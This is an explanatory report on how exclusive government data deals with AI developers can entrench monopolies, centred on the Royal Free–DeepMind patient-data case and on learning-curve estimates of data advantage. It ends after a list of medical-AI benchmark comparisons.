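# Exclusive government data partnerships with AI developers and the risk of entrenched monopoly

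## What a government data partnership grants, and how it can entrench a company

A government data partnership is an arrangement in which a public body gives a company access to data it holds, in return for a service, money, investment or research. These deals can differ greatly. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) reports that in November 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), began sending identifiable records on some 1.6 million patients to a single company, Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind. By contrast, ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words* reports that Estonia's justice ministry offered a corpus of almost 4 billion words of Estonian free of charge to Facebook's owner, Meta, and to other developers of language models.

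Meta's competitors can gather a good deal of Estonian text from the web without asking any ministry, but DeepMind's competitors would need a hospital's agreement to get five years of blood tests from north London. The worry about monopoly starts with data that competitors can't get without such agreement.

### What governments hold that companies lack

Much of the data a state holds about people is complete because they had little or no choice about providing it. The law requires people to register births and file any tax returns they owe, and hardly anyone refuses a blood test in an emergency department. A company's data, by contrast, leave out everyone who never became a customer. NHS England offers researchers coded datasets that cover the whole of England, according to its page *NHS Research Secure Data Environment Network and NHS DigiTrials*.

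The records also go back a long way, because ministries last longer than most products. Officials can link them using an identifier such as the NHS number, which connects a blood test to a hospital admission and, years later, to a cause of death. The Royal Free transfer covered only one hospital group, but it combined the results of every blood test from the previous five years with demographic details, diagnoses and admissions.

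The economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman argue in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022) that in fields such as policing, health care and education, government data either exceed what private firms can obtain or have no private substitute. Companies commonly get access to these data by selling the state a service. A software contract can therefore give a company access that no rival has, even if no official intended to grant an advantage.

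### Four rights in one deal

A government data partnership can grant a company some of four permissions without the others. People arguing about these deals tend to treat the four as one by asking whether a company "has" the data.

The mildest right a partnership can grant is to see data while providing a service. Any firm that hosts a hospital's records, or sends alerts based on them, has to handle them. DeepMind's Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury, needed blood results to work. If a company has only this right, its access ends when the service does.

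A right to build a product for the public body goes further, and its scope depends on how the contract is worded. The public knew the Royal Free's agreement with Google as a kidney app, but besides kidney alerts it covered "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" across a range of illnesses and organs, and a trial platform for selling analysis to NHS hospitals in general. A company can develop a tool inside one hospital and then sell it to others.

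A partnership can also grant the right to train a model that the company keeps. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London agreed to give DeepMind one million anonymised eye scans for research into detecting disease earlier. DeepMind was to keep every algorithm the research produced, and Powles and Hodson regard the chance to train those algorithms as what DeepMind really received in return. A company can return or delete the scans and still own the algorithms trained on them. A company can also gain this right because the agreement doesn't rule it out. DeepMind said that Streams used no AI "for the moment", but no term of the Royal Free agreement restricted the use of AI on the records.

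The last right is to stop others from doing the same. Powles and Hodson, severe critics of the Royal Free deal, do not allege that DeepMind had this right. In their view, its access did not in principle prevent the NHS from giving other companies the same access.

The valuable right for an AI company is usually the right to keep the model, and restricting only the data does not remove it. Beraja and colleagues note in a footnote to their economic model that law or technology may stop a firm from reusing government data commercially, but the effect on innovation is much the same if the firm can reuse the algorithm it trained on that data. A clause requiring the firm to delete the records therefore greatly helps protect privacy but does little for competition.

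### Who decides, what is removed, and where the data sit

Data protection law separates the *data controller*, which decides why and how personal data are used, from the *data processor*, which handles them on the controller's instructions. In *A guide to controllers and processors*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), classifies organisations by who actually makes the decisions, "regardless of how they are described in any contract". One sign of a controller is that it gains commercially from the processing, beyond its fee for the service. By that test, a company that trains its own model on patient records looks like a controller, even if its contract describes it as a processor.

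In an ICO example that Powles and Hodson cite, a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company is more than a processor because it uses its own secret methods to decide which data to collect and how to analyse them. Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind was arguably a joint controller with the Royal Free in the same way. After the ICO finished a year-long investigation, DeepMind wrote that, as it understood the regulator's view, the hospital had stayed in control throughout and DeepMind was only a processor. The distinction matters because the controller carries most of the legal responsibility and a processor may not pursue purposes of its own.

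*De-identified data* are records without names and other direct identifiers. NHS England explains on its *Secure Data Environment* page that it replaces names, addresses and NHS numbers with artificial information. Some people might still be recognised, such as a patient with a rare disease in a small town. De-identification makes almost no difference to the risk of monopoly, because an eye scan is equally useful for training a model with or without the patient's name.

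A *secure data environment* is a controlled computer system in which approved users analyse data without taking copies away. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Data access policy update* (2023) contrasts this with the older practice of data sharing, in which the NHS sends an extract to whoever asked for it. The environment lets the NHS control who enters, which data they see, what they do there and which findings they take out. The EU's Data Governance Act defines a close equivalent, in which the operator supervises exports and any calculation of new data from the old. Trained AI models are the hard case, because if the operator treats a model as a finding that the company may take out, the company gets much of the records' commercial value even though the records never leave.

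### Exclusivity, lock-in and moats

*Legal exclusivity* is a term in a law, licence or contract that bars the public body from giving others the same access. In 2000 Iceland granted deCODE Genetics an exclusive licence to exploit a database of the nation's health records. Such terms are now hard to defend in much of Europe. The UK government's *Creating the right framework to realise the benefits for patients* (2019) instructs NHS bodies not to give any organisation sole access to raw NHS data. As worded, that instruction does not cover a model trained on the data, although the same principles also rule out terms that would keep benefits from reaching the whole NHS.

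*Practical exclusivity* means that only one company has access, though nothing forbids giving it to others. This can happen when a public body never invites a second company. DeepMind had this position at the Royal Free, where doctors approached the company themselves. Official vocabulary can make practical exclusivity more likely. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* that British officials call their arrangements with AI suppliers "collaborations" and avoid the word "procurement", a process for which British policy requires competitive tenders.

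EU law tries to prohibit both forms of exclusivity. Article 4 of the Data Governance Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reprints in *Re-use of certain categories of protected data held by public sector bodies*, prohibits agreements that grant exclusive rights over protected public data, as well as agreements and practices that have this as their "objective or effect". It makes an exception for services in the general interest that could not otherwise exist, and the chapter does not apply to data held by cultural and educational establishments or to data protected for national security. The wording may change, since the Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), has announced its negotiating position on simplifying EU data rules.

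*Lock-in* occurs when a customer cannot change supplier without large cost, delay or disruption, such as a hospital that would have to move years of records and retrain its staff. A *regulatory moat* is a lasting lead over rivals that comes from law or official permission. For example, Chinese facial recognition firms can get the police's street-camera footage only by winning a government contract, and a rival without one has no lawful way to film the same streets.

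All of these risk *entrenchment*, a market position that persists because rivals cannot obtain what the leader has, even when their product or price is better. A start-up might design a better eye-scan tool than DeepMind's and still lose because it could not get enough scans. Moorfields sees more patients a year than any other eye hospital in Europe or the United States, so the start-up could not go to another hospital of the same size.

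### Two routes to entrenchment

On the *learning route*, the company learns something from the data that rivals cannot learn. The best evidence comes from Chinese facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues sorted firms that had won a first contract from a police agency by how many high-resolution cameras the local authorities had bought per resident. All the firms had a state customer, but some got far more video than others. The two groups had released software at a similar pace before their contracts. Three years afterwards, the firms with less data had increased their output by nearly six commercial products, meaning products for private customers such as shops. The firms with data-rich contracts had released about two more than that, or roughly a third more.

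The study is strong evidence that government data spill over into private markets. It is weaker evidence of entrenchment, because the economists counted software releases but did not measure prices or market shares, or ask whether other firms ever caught up, and because Chinese agencies were signing thousands of contracts. The claim that the lead becomes permanent rests mostly on argument. Powles and Hodson expected other companies to become less willing and able to repeat DeepMind's work over time. They had also heard that start-ups were already avoiding fields DeepMind had entered, though they call this anecdotal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) claims more broadly that proprietary datasets give established firms a competitive edge in general-purpose AI.

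The learning route also depends on the data being scarce. In the economists' model, the gain can shrink to nothing when private data are a good enough substitute, and Estonia may be such a case. The Estonian Language Institute manages the corpus, and its director, Arvi Tavast, believes the big developers have probably processed far more Estonian text than the corpus contains, according to ERR News in *EKI*.

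In the *dependence route*, a company can become entrenched without learning from the data, because it runs the system through which they flow and the public body cannot easily replace it. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), documents how this works in cloud computing. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Providers charge fees for moving data out, their interfaces do not match, and staff who know one system do not know the other. Some customers may stay because they are satisfied, and customers did praise the quality of the services. The CMA still concluded that the barriers "lock customers into their initial choice of provider", and it expects Microsoft and Amazon to keep their leading positions.

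Cloud computing is a wider market than government data, but public bodies report a similar problem there. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British local government, complained of having almost no alternative suppliers. Microsoft's contracts since 2018 total more than £1 billion, nearly three times those of the next-largest supplier, the data-software company Palantir.

A supplier that the government depends on can be nearly impossible to remove, even if it meets all its obligations as a data processor, holds no exclusive rights and has no AI model of its own. Rules about who may use the data do not address this dependence.

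The cases show different routes to entrenchment. The Royal Free deal is mainly about learning, although by late 2016 DeepMind was also advertising infrastructure for the NHS that other developers could build on, which would have created dependence too. Palantir's work for the NHS mainly raises the question of dependence. Estonia and Singapore give several companies access, which weakens the learning route. It is often hard to tell which route applies to *frontier developers*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their agreements with governments are often *memorandums of understanding*, statements of intended cooperation that usually create no enforceable duties.

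Anyone judging a deal, whether an official, a legislator or a suspicious patient, has to answer roughly these questions:

1. Does the law allow this company to have these data, and this much of them?
2. How long would the advantage last?
3. Should anyone get exclusive access, and in return for what?
4. Could the public body offer the data to every developer on the same terms?
5. If the data are too sensitive for that, could several companies work on them under state control?
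6. If the company is to run the system, how would the public body replace it?
7. What do the signed documents oblige each side to do?
8. Do the people in the records know, and can they refuse?
9. Who is answerable when something goes wrong, and who can enforce the terms?

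## Checking the legal basis and the amount of data: Royal Free and DeepMind

Before a public body sends people's records to a company, it needs to define the purpose narrowly enough that an outsider could tell whether a given use falls outside it. It then needs to find a legal ground for that purpose, cut the data to what the purpose requires, and tell the people in the records early enough for them to object. The order matters because the amount of data needed depends on the purpose, and patients can't object to a transfer that has already happened.

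Most of this is ordinary regulatory advice. In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the ICO told hospitals to assess privacy risks during planning, ask whether the amount of data is proportionate, and establish the correct legal basis from the start.

Doctors at the Royal Free approached DeepMind in July 2015. According to Powles and Hodson, the hospital group signed an agreement with Google UK at the end of September, began its privacy assessment on 8 October and started sending data on 18 November. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning that it involved millions of identifiable records. Patients could not learn the scale of the transfer until *New Scientist* reported it on 29 April 2016. The reporter was Hodson, who is also one of the deal's main academic critics.

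### A narrow app and a broad agreement

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function with few or no early symptoms. Doctors mostly catch it through a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear quickly. A result could sit on an office computer for hours before anyone looked at it. The Streams app checked each result as it came in and sent an alert to a clinician's iPhone. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*, a study of how staff experienced the app, describes how each alert came with a graph of earlier results, warnings of life-threatening complications and the patient's medical history.

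Streams used no machine learning. It ran a fixed formula that NHS England had published in June 2014 for hospitals everywhere to use. The formula compares a new creatinine result with the same patient's results from the past year and flags a rise of about 50% or more. Royal Free London called it "a simple decision tree". DeepMind acknowledged that the formula misses some cases and raises some false alarms, and hoped to build a better one eventually. Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the NHS on patient confidentiality as National Data Guardian, met both parties in May 2016. Caldicott (2016), in *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian’s Panel*, recorded their position that any research towards a better formula could use anonymised or pseudonymised data and that they would seek ethical approval for it.

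The purpose DeepMind gave the public was clear and modest, but the one in the signed agreement went far beyond kidney alerts. A memorandum of understanding from January 2016, made public only through a freedom of information request, added plans to predict deaths and readmissions, manage beds and read heart traces in labour. The memorandum was not legally binding, and each project was to have its own agreement, but Powles and Hodson point out that the 2015 agreement already covered many of the medical tools.

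The agreement set some limits. ITPro's *Google's DeepMind can read 1.6 million NHS patients' records* reported that Google could not use the records in other parts of its business, and had to return or destroy them after September 2017. Powles and Hodson, working from the same document, found little or no legal backing for DeepMind's promise never to link the records to Google accounts. A lawyer hired by DeepMind's own reviewers thought that linking them would have breached the contracts. The eight-page agreement was poorly drafted if careful readers can't agree on whether it contains so basic a safeguard. DeepMind conceded in 2017 that it "could have been much more detailed" about both the project and the rules for handling data.

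A broad purpose clause also makes the remaining steps nearly impossible. Five years of records are far too many for testing a kidney alert, but they may not be too many for the "range of diagnoses and organ systems" that the agreement covered.

### The direct care argument

Before an English hospital shares identifiable patient records, it has to comply with both data protection law and the common law duty of confidence, which judges developed case by case. The data protection law at that time was the Data Protection Act 1998, which allowed health professionals, and others with an equivalent duty of confidentiality, to process data when this was necessary for medical purposes.

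When NHS staff share records to treat a patient, they rely on the patient's *implied consent* to meet the duty of confidence. A surgeon, for example, doesn't have to ask permission before briefing the nurse who takes over after the operation. The NHS calls this kind of sharing *direct care*. To use identifiable records for other purposes, a hospital needs explicit consent or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, a route that exists because asking very large numbers of patients is impractical.

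The Royal Free relied on direct care as the legal basis for everyone in the dataset. It reasoned that kidney injury is common in hospital, so any patient might need a Streams alert one day, and the doctor who received it would want the patient's history immediately. Powles and Hodson accept this reasoning for patients whose blood tests lead doctors to intervene. They object that if it covered everyone, DeepMind could hold the records of every NHS patient in case one of them needed Streams some day. The dataset included people who had never had the blood test, had left the hospital's care or had died.

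Caldicott had a simpler objection, that an app nobody is using to treat patients can't be part of their treatment. The hospital told her office that Streams was not yet in clinical use and that staff had done only small-scale testing of a prototype, so in October 2016 the National Data Guardian (2016) concluded that implied consent did not apply. That December, the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) made this a general rule that work to develop new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it. Implied consent also has to match what patients would reasonably expect, and Caldicott did not believe that it had.

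Royal Free London's best reply was that the NHS routinely uses real patient data to check that new systems work, and that no responsible hospital would deploy an untested one. Caldicott agreed that the testing mattered and that hospitals needed clearer guidance, which the Department of Health began looking at. The rules do seem to have had a real gap here. Powles and Hodson themselves write that storing and formatting a whole hospital's records does not fit naturally into any of the situations that section 251 approval is meant for.

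A gap in the rules doesn't give a hospital a legal basis for sharing data. The Royal Free could have consulted the regulators before it sent the data, but it didn't. Its only outside check was a self-assessment form on computer security, which NHS Digital reviewed after the data had begun to move. The hospital could also have tested with far fewer real patients' data. DeepMind later built a large set of simulated hospital records for this kind of work and began sharing it with a few other companies, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), a group of outside reviewers that the company had appointed.

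The argument resurfaced in June 2018, when the law firm Linklaters finished an audit that the regulator had required. The auditors concluded that the hospital's use of Streams was lawful. They argued that confidential information may be shared if doing so would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The National Data Guardian (2018) rejected that test. It came largely from a 2000 case about anonymised information, decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. Judges had since moved towards asking what the patient would reasonably expect. Caldicott had no power to rule on the common law, so her letter did not settle the question.

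For an official, the patient's expectation is still a safer test than the doctor's conscience. Doctors who believe in a project will rarely have qualms about it, and the Royal Free's doctors plainly believed in this one.

### How many records a kidney alert needs

The hospital sent records of every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010. It told Caldicott that the data included laboratory results, imaging and administrative records, and that it might add outpatient and GP records later. Some of the diagnoses, such as diabetes and kidney stones, were clearly connected with kidney injury, but others, such as a broken bone, were not.

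The Royal Free said that more than one in six inpatients had acute kidney injury, and DeepMind's reviewers gave a range of 13% to 18% of admissions. On those figures, about five in six inpatients would never need treatment for the condition that justified the transfer. This is only a rough guide to the share of patients who could benefit. Streams also monitored patients whose tests turned out normal, which raises that share, but the dataset included years of records on former patients who could benefit only if they came back, which lowers it.

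The hospital sent old records so that a doctor who got an alert would know what else was wrong with the patient. That is a good reason to show a patient's history once there is an alert, but a weak one for copying everyone's history in advance. Powles and Hodson proposed that DeepMind fetch past records only for patients who had just had the relevant blood test. They said that if the hospital's computers could not handle such requests in real time, the hospital ought to fix that.

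Caldicott asked in June 2016 whether the amount of sharing was proportionate. Two years later, after reading the audit, she still had doubts about using so much data on so many people for a system that would help "disproportionately few" of them.

### What patients knew

The hospital told patients on its website that it shared information with other organisations for their care, including some outside the NHS. The website did not name DeepMind or describe the project. Patients could opt out, but the Royal Free publicised this only in May 2016, after the press coverage began.

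It is possible to tell a large population in advance. Powles and Hodson cite Connecting Care, a 2015 project that linked patient records in and around Bristol. Its organisers sent everyone in the community information by post, naming the parties involved and explaining how to opt out. They had a stronger case than the Royal Free for including everybody, because several care providers would share one record system.

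### The Information Commissioner's findings

The privacy campaign group medConfidential, in *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*, recounts that it complained to the regulators in June 2016. By then the ICO had already opened an investigation. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced the outcome on 3 July 2017. Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017) and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, set out her findings:

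- The hospital had no valid basis for meeting its duty of confidence, so the processing breached that duty. Denham rejected the claim that the testing was direct care.
- The hospital had not adequately informed patients, which made the processing "neither fair nor transparent". Someone who had gone to the emergency department would not expect an outside company to use their records to test a phone app.
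- The hospital had not shown that it was necessary and proportionate to provide 1.6 million records, and the number was excessive.
- Patients had a legal right to object but could not use it, because they did not know.
- The 2015 agreement did too little to keep the data to a minimum and the processing to a limited purpose.
- The hospital had done its privacy assessment too late. The ICO noted that DeepMind already had patient data by then.

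The findings showed that the hospital had breached four of the Act's data protection principles. Denham wrote that the shortcomings "were avoidable", and she did not think the hospital had been forced to choose between having the app and complying with the law.

The hospital signed an undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator. It agreed to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trial, explain how it would respect its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy assessment, and commission the audit that Linklaters later carried out. The hospital did not have to stop using Streams, which kept running on patients' data while it made these changes. In July 2019 the ICO confirmed that the hospital had completed every action and that it had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was then using data.

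Denham imposed no fine. The law firm Allen & Overy (now A&O Shearman) explained in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that a fine required a breach "likely to cause substantial damage or substantial distress", which would have been hard to show. SCL's *ICO Ruling on Royal Free and Google DeepMind Trial* (2017) noted that the undertaking only obliged the hospital to do what the Act already required. It added that cynics might conclude that a health trust with good intentions can break the law without any real penalty.

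### DeepMind's answer

All these findings were against the hospital. DeepMind said in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that it was only a processor, and Denham's letter to the Royal Free supports this. She wrote that DeepMind was the hospital's processor and that the hospital had kept its responsibilities as controller. The lawyer who advised the company's review panel agreed, and found no evidence that DeepMind had breached confidence or broken its agreement.

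Allen & Overy went further and called DeepMind's involvement "in many ways, a red herring". If the Royal Free had built and tested Streams on its own, it would still have failed to inform patients, and the testing would still not have been direct care. This argument is right about most of the findings but less convincing about the weak contract, which mattered only because an outside company held the data. It also leaves out why many people cared about the case. Few patients would object as strongly to their own hospital testing an app on their records as to Google's sister company doing so.

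Powles and Hodson had leaned towards joint control partly because the hospital had shown little specific understanding of how DeepMind processed the data, but they worked from public documents. Denham had a year and the power to investigate, so her view deserves more weight. Patients later sued Google and DeepMind.

Even so, DeepMind admitted mistakes. It said it had failed to see that it was accountable to patients as well as doctors: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." It also said it had been wrong not to publicise the work in 2015. In November 2016, DeepMind and the hospital had replaced the old agreement with a much more detailed contract, and DeepMind had begun publishing its NHS contracts.

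The BBC's *Google NHS deal rebuked again by DeepMind panel* reported that the review panel's chair, Julian Huppert, also said DeepMind "would be well-advised to remind partners of their responsibilities". This advice is useful to any company in DeepMind's position, because a data processor can comply with the law and still lose the public's trust when its customer neglects one of its responsibilities.

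### The argument about market power

Powles and Hodson's article is mostly about privacy, but its concern about competition makes the case relevant to monopoly. They point out that hospital datasets are publicly generated and hard to get. If one company trains algorithms on such a dataset and keeps them, anyone else who wants to benefit must either accept the company's terms or repeat the training at their own expense, with no clear route to the data. Powles and Hodson compare this with gas pipes and electricity cables. A second company could lay its own, but the cost and the existing network's advantages usually deter it.

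They add that DeepMind had aims beyond an app. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman spoke in 2016 of "a single, back-end canonical record" from which the NHS could release data in a controlled way. Whoever builds that record has influence over every product that draws on it. As a remedy, they propose that the NHS heavily limit the dataset and let several public and private developers work on the problem at once in an open competition. They present monopoly as a danger for policymakers to prevent, and say explicitly that they are not predicting it.

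DeepMind and the Royal Free replied jointly in March 2017 that the article misrepresented how the NHS uses technology. They said every hospital trust has IT systems that give clinicians current and past patient information under the same rules. This is a fair point about Streams as an app. A hospital's ordinary records supplier also holds a lot of identifiable data, and that is not considered a monopoly on medical knowledge. But the reply does not address the breadth of the 2015 agreement, or the research deals in which DeepMind did keep the algorithms.

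DeepMind gave a fuller answer on competition to its own reviewers, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), which had made "anti-monopoly" one of twelve principles for judging the company. DeepMind said that it did not require partners to work exclusively with it, that it helped improve datasets which others could then use, and that it had built Streams on FHIR, an open standard for exchanging health records, so that other firms' software could work alongside Streams. The panel was encouraged by this and by the plan to build Streams from modules that a hospital could easily swap. It still warned that DeepMind might exert "excessive monopoly power" through lock-in, which it knew was common in IT.

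The panel was more worried about Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. It asked what would stop Alphabet from overriding DeepMind's promises, and urged DeepMind to make its separation from Alphabet harder to undo. Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google. The Royal Free replaced its DeepMind agreements with Google ones in September 2019. The hospital's statements do not suggest that anyone broke DeepMind's promise to keep patient data away from Google accounts, but Google was now running the app instead of DeepMind.

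The panel's independence was also limited. DeepMind chose its members and gave it £50,000 a year to commission outside experts, but members signed no secrecy agreements and picked their own advisers. Powles and Hodson had expected such a board to be too close to the company to criticise it. The panel's 2018 report was more critical than they had expected, but it could only make recommendations.

### Whether Streams helped patients

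A team led by University College London published the evaluation in July 2019. It compared patients before and after the Royal Free introduced Streams in 2017, and compared both groups with patients at another hospital that did not have it. Streams came with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the app.

Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, studied patients who already had kidney injury when they arrived as emergencies. Staff recognised the condition faster, but there was no step change in patients' kidney recovery or survival, and the gradual improvements at the Royal Free were not significantly greater than those at the other hospital.

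*Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* covers patients who developed kidney injury after admission, for whom early warning should help more. The study again found no effect on recovery. The odds of recovery were the same with and without the new pathway, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm.

Specialists took a median of 14 minutes to review an alert, so about half of the reviews took longer. Med-Tech News misreported this, saying that doctors could now respond to urgent cases in 14 minutes or less.

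The clearest gain was a 17% fall in average costs, or £2,123 per patient, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind’s Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds* (2019). The plausible range ran from about £200 to about £4,000, and the estimate excluded the cost of providing the technology. The hospital had refused a request to disclose what it was paying under the 2016 contract, according to Business Insider's *The NHS refused to reveal how much it's paying Google's DeepMind*, so outsiders could not tell whether the NHS saved money overall.

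Suleyman and other DeepMind staff co-wrote the emergency-admissions paper. They had an interest in reporting larger benefits, which makes its modest clinical results more believable. Nurses also reported saving up to two hours a day. Streams was probably useful, but that does not justify using 1.6 million records as test data, since nothing in the evaluation indicates that the developers needed that many to build it.

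### What the case shows about monopoly

DeepMind had exclusive access to the Royal Free's records in practice, though Powles and Hodson identify no clause that barred the hospital from sharing them with others. There is little sign that the company learned much from the records that rivals could not learn. Streams used a public formula. The ICO treated DeepMind as a processor, and Linklaters concluded that it used patient information only to provide Streams. DeepMind trained its model for predicting kidney injury on the records of US veterans.

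DeepMind may also have gained in less direct ways. Suleyman said in July 2016 that work with the Royal Free had already brought "some success" in working out how to combine data from the hundred or more databases that a hospital may run. This experience is valuable, and DeepMind would keep it even if a contract clause required it to delete the records. The partnership also gave DeepMind a well-known first customer, and the Imperial, Taunton and Yeovil hospital trusts signed up for Streams afterwards.

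Little came of the 2015 terms, but that does not show they were harmless. Journalists, campaigners and regulators intervened within months, and a tighter contract replaced the agreement ten months before it would have expired. Nobody can know what DeepMind would have built under the original wording if *New Scientist* had not investigated.

The research at Moorfields Eye Hospital fits the monopoly argument better, because DeepMind kept the algorithms. But the hospital limited this advantage by keeping control of the cleaned and improved set of eye scans the project produced, which it could offer to other organisations or withdraw from DeepMind.

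Streams never became the infrastructure that Suleyman had described. Google confirmed in August 2021 that it was shutting the app down. The closure is poor evidence for a monopoly, but it shows that relying on a single supplier also carries the risk that the supplier will lose interest and leave.

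## Estimating how much lasting advantage the data gives

Even with a lawful basis for sharing records, a public body needs to know whether sharing them with one company would shut out its competitors. That depends on how fast a model improves with more records, whether competitors can find substitute data, how quickly the records become outdated, and whether the company can use what it learns in products it sells elsewhere. Officials will rarely get precise answers, but rough ones are often enough to tell a lead of many years from one that will soon disappear.

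### How fast accuracy improves with more data

Researchers plot a model's error against the number of records they trained it on, and call the result a *learning curve*. It often has roughly this shape:

error = floor + a × n^(−b)

Here *n* is the number of records. The floor is the error that no amount of data removes, for example because the doctors who labelled the scans disagreed. The rest is the *reducible error*. It depends on *a*, which engineers can lower by designing a better model, and on *b*, which sets how steeply the error falls as records accumulate, so a big dataset helps more when *b* is larger.

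Suppose one company holds 1.6 million records, the number of patients in the Royal Free transfer, and a rival holds 100,000. If the two are equally good at building models, the larger holder's reducible error is 16^(−b) times the rival's, because it has 16 times the records. With b = 0.3, it makes about 44% as many avoidable mistakes as the rival, and with b = 0.1, about 76%.

| Exponent *b* | Holder's reducible error as a share of the rival's | Cut in reducible error from doubling the records | Records needed to halve the reducible error |
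|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44% | 19% | 10 times as many |
| 0.1 | 76% | 7% | about 1,000 times as many |
| 0.03 | 92% | 2% | about 10 billion times as many |

All three exponents are realistic. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models at the Chinese company Baidu on samples that roughly doubled each time. They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35, where theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Across that range, a developer with 16 times as much data as its rival could have between 38% and 82% of the rival's reducible error. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives part of the reason for the low exponents. When a problem has very many variables, the exponent is small and doubling the data gains little.

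The exponent of 0.03 comes from models trained on satellite images, which governments hold in bulk. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports it for training sets of 5,000 to 1 million images. The exponent describes the loss the models minimise during training, which is only a rough guide to how useful a finished product would be.

Hestness and colleagues also found that a better model design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper, which helps a rival with good engineers. With b = 0.1, the rival in the example could cancel a 16-fold lead in records by designing a model with 24% less reducible error, but with b = 0.3 it would need 56% less.

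The holder's advantage also depends on the floor, the error that more data can't remove. Suppose the rival's tool misreads 10% of scans, and b is 0.3. If half of those mistakes are unavoidable, the holder's tool misreads about 7.2%, and a hospital might well pay for the difference. If nine-tenths are unavoidable, the holder's tool misreads 9.4%, and few buyers would notice. A rival is much worse off if it has too few records to reach the minimum accuracy that a regulator or hospital will accept. Hestness and colleagues describe a region of very small datasets in which models do little better than guessing.

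An official can estimate *b* from the hospital's own data instead of relying on other people's research. Before agreeing to a full transfer, the hospital can let a company train on a small sample, then on larger ones, and plot the errors. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that, for chest X-rays, the slope of the curve at 50 training examples strongly correlated with the accuracy the models eventually reached. The curve may flatten early for simpler data. *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* followed accuracy on 16 clinical datasets, usually from 500 to 50,000 records. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, typically stopped improving with far fewer records than more complex methods did.

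A pilot like this could mislead, because a curve measured on small samples can bend later. But if the curve flattens at 50,000 records, a company with a million has little advantage over its rivals and no good reason to ask for that many. The Royal Free could have used such evidence to judge whether its transfer was proportionate, at least for any work that involved training a model.

### Whether rivals can find a substitute

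The strongest evidence that rivals may lack a substitute for exclusive data comes from models that predict what will happen next in a patient's medical record. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained such models on a public database covering 267,773 patients of one Boston medical centre. Predictions improved as the models grew to 28 million parameters (adjustable numbers), then levelled off because the researchers had run out of data.

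Epic Systems, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, trained its Comet models on the records of 118 million patients, about 440 times as many (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*). The largest model had 1 billion parameters, and accuracy on most of the medical tasks was still rising at that size. The records come from a pool to which 310 health systems contribute, and only contributors can use the pool or the tools built from it. A start-up with the Boston database can copy Epic's method but can't train on nearly as many patients.

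Epic's results don't quite prove a lasting advantage. Epic enlarged its models and training data together, so *b* can't be estimated from the results. It also compared Comet with simpler models trained on the same data, not with the best model a rival could build with less. Comet's lead over the simpler models was sometimes modest. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Comet scored 0.770 and the best simpler model 0.717 on AUC, a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simpler models did better at predicting heart attacks and strokes in patients treated for high cholesterol.

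With medical images, rivals need much less data. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took two freely available X-ray models and continued training them on between 30,000 and 3.5 million images from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. For some tasks, 30,000 images were enough to beat the original models. A rival could therefore start with a free model, but it would still need some images from the hospital where the tool will be used, because scanners, patients and reporting habits differ between hospitals. A hospital that wants competition could get a good deal of it by offering 30,000 images to each of several companies instead of 3.5 million to one.

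Rivals may also be able to skip the specialist data and use a general-purpose model. Most recent medical comparisons support this:

- *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general model that the company has since replaced, scored 39.2% and clearly beat the best specialist.
- In *HIVMedQA* (2025), medically trained models did no better than general ones on questions about HIV. The exception was Google's MedGemma, which often came second.
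- *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models appraise medical research papers. Specialists and the general models they came from mostly got similar scores, and only one pair differed significantly.
- *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models for medical images had an advantage in some areas but not consistently. It advises buyers not to treat a specialist label as evidence that a product suits their patients.

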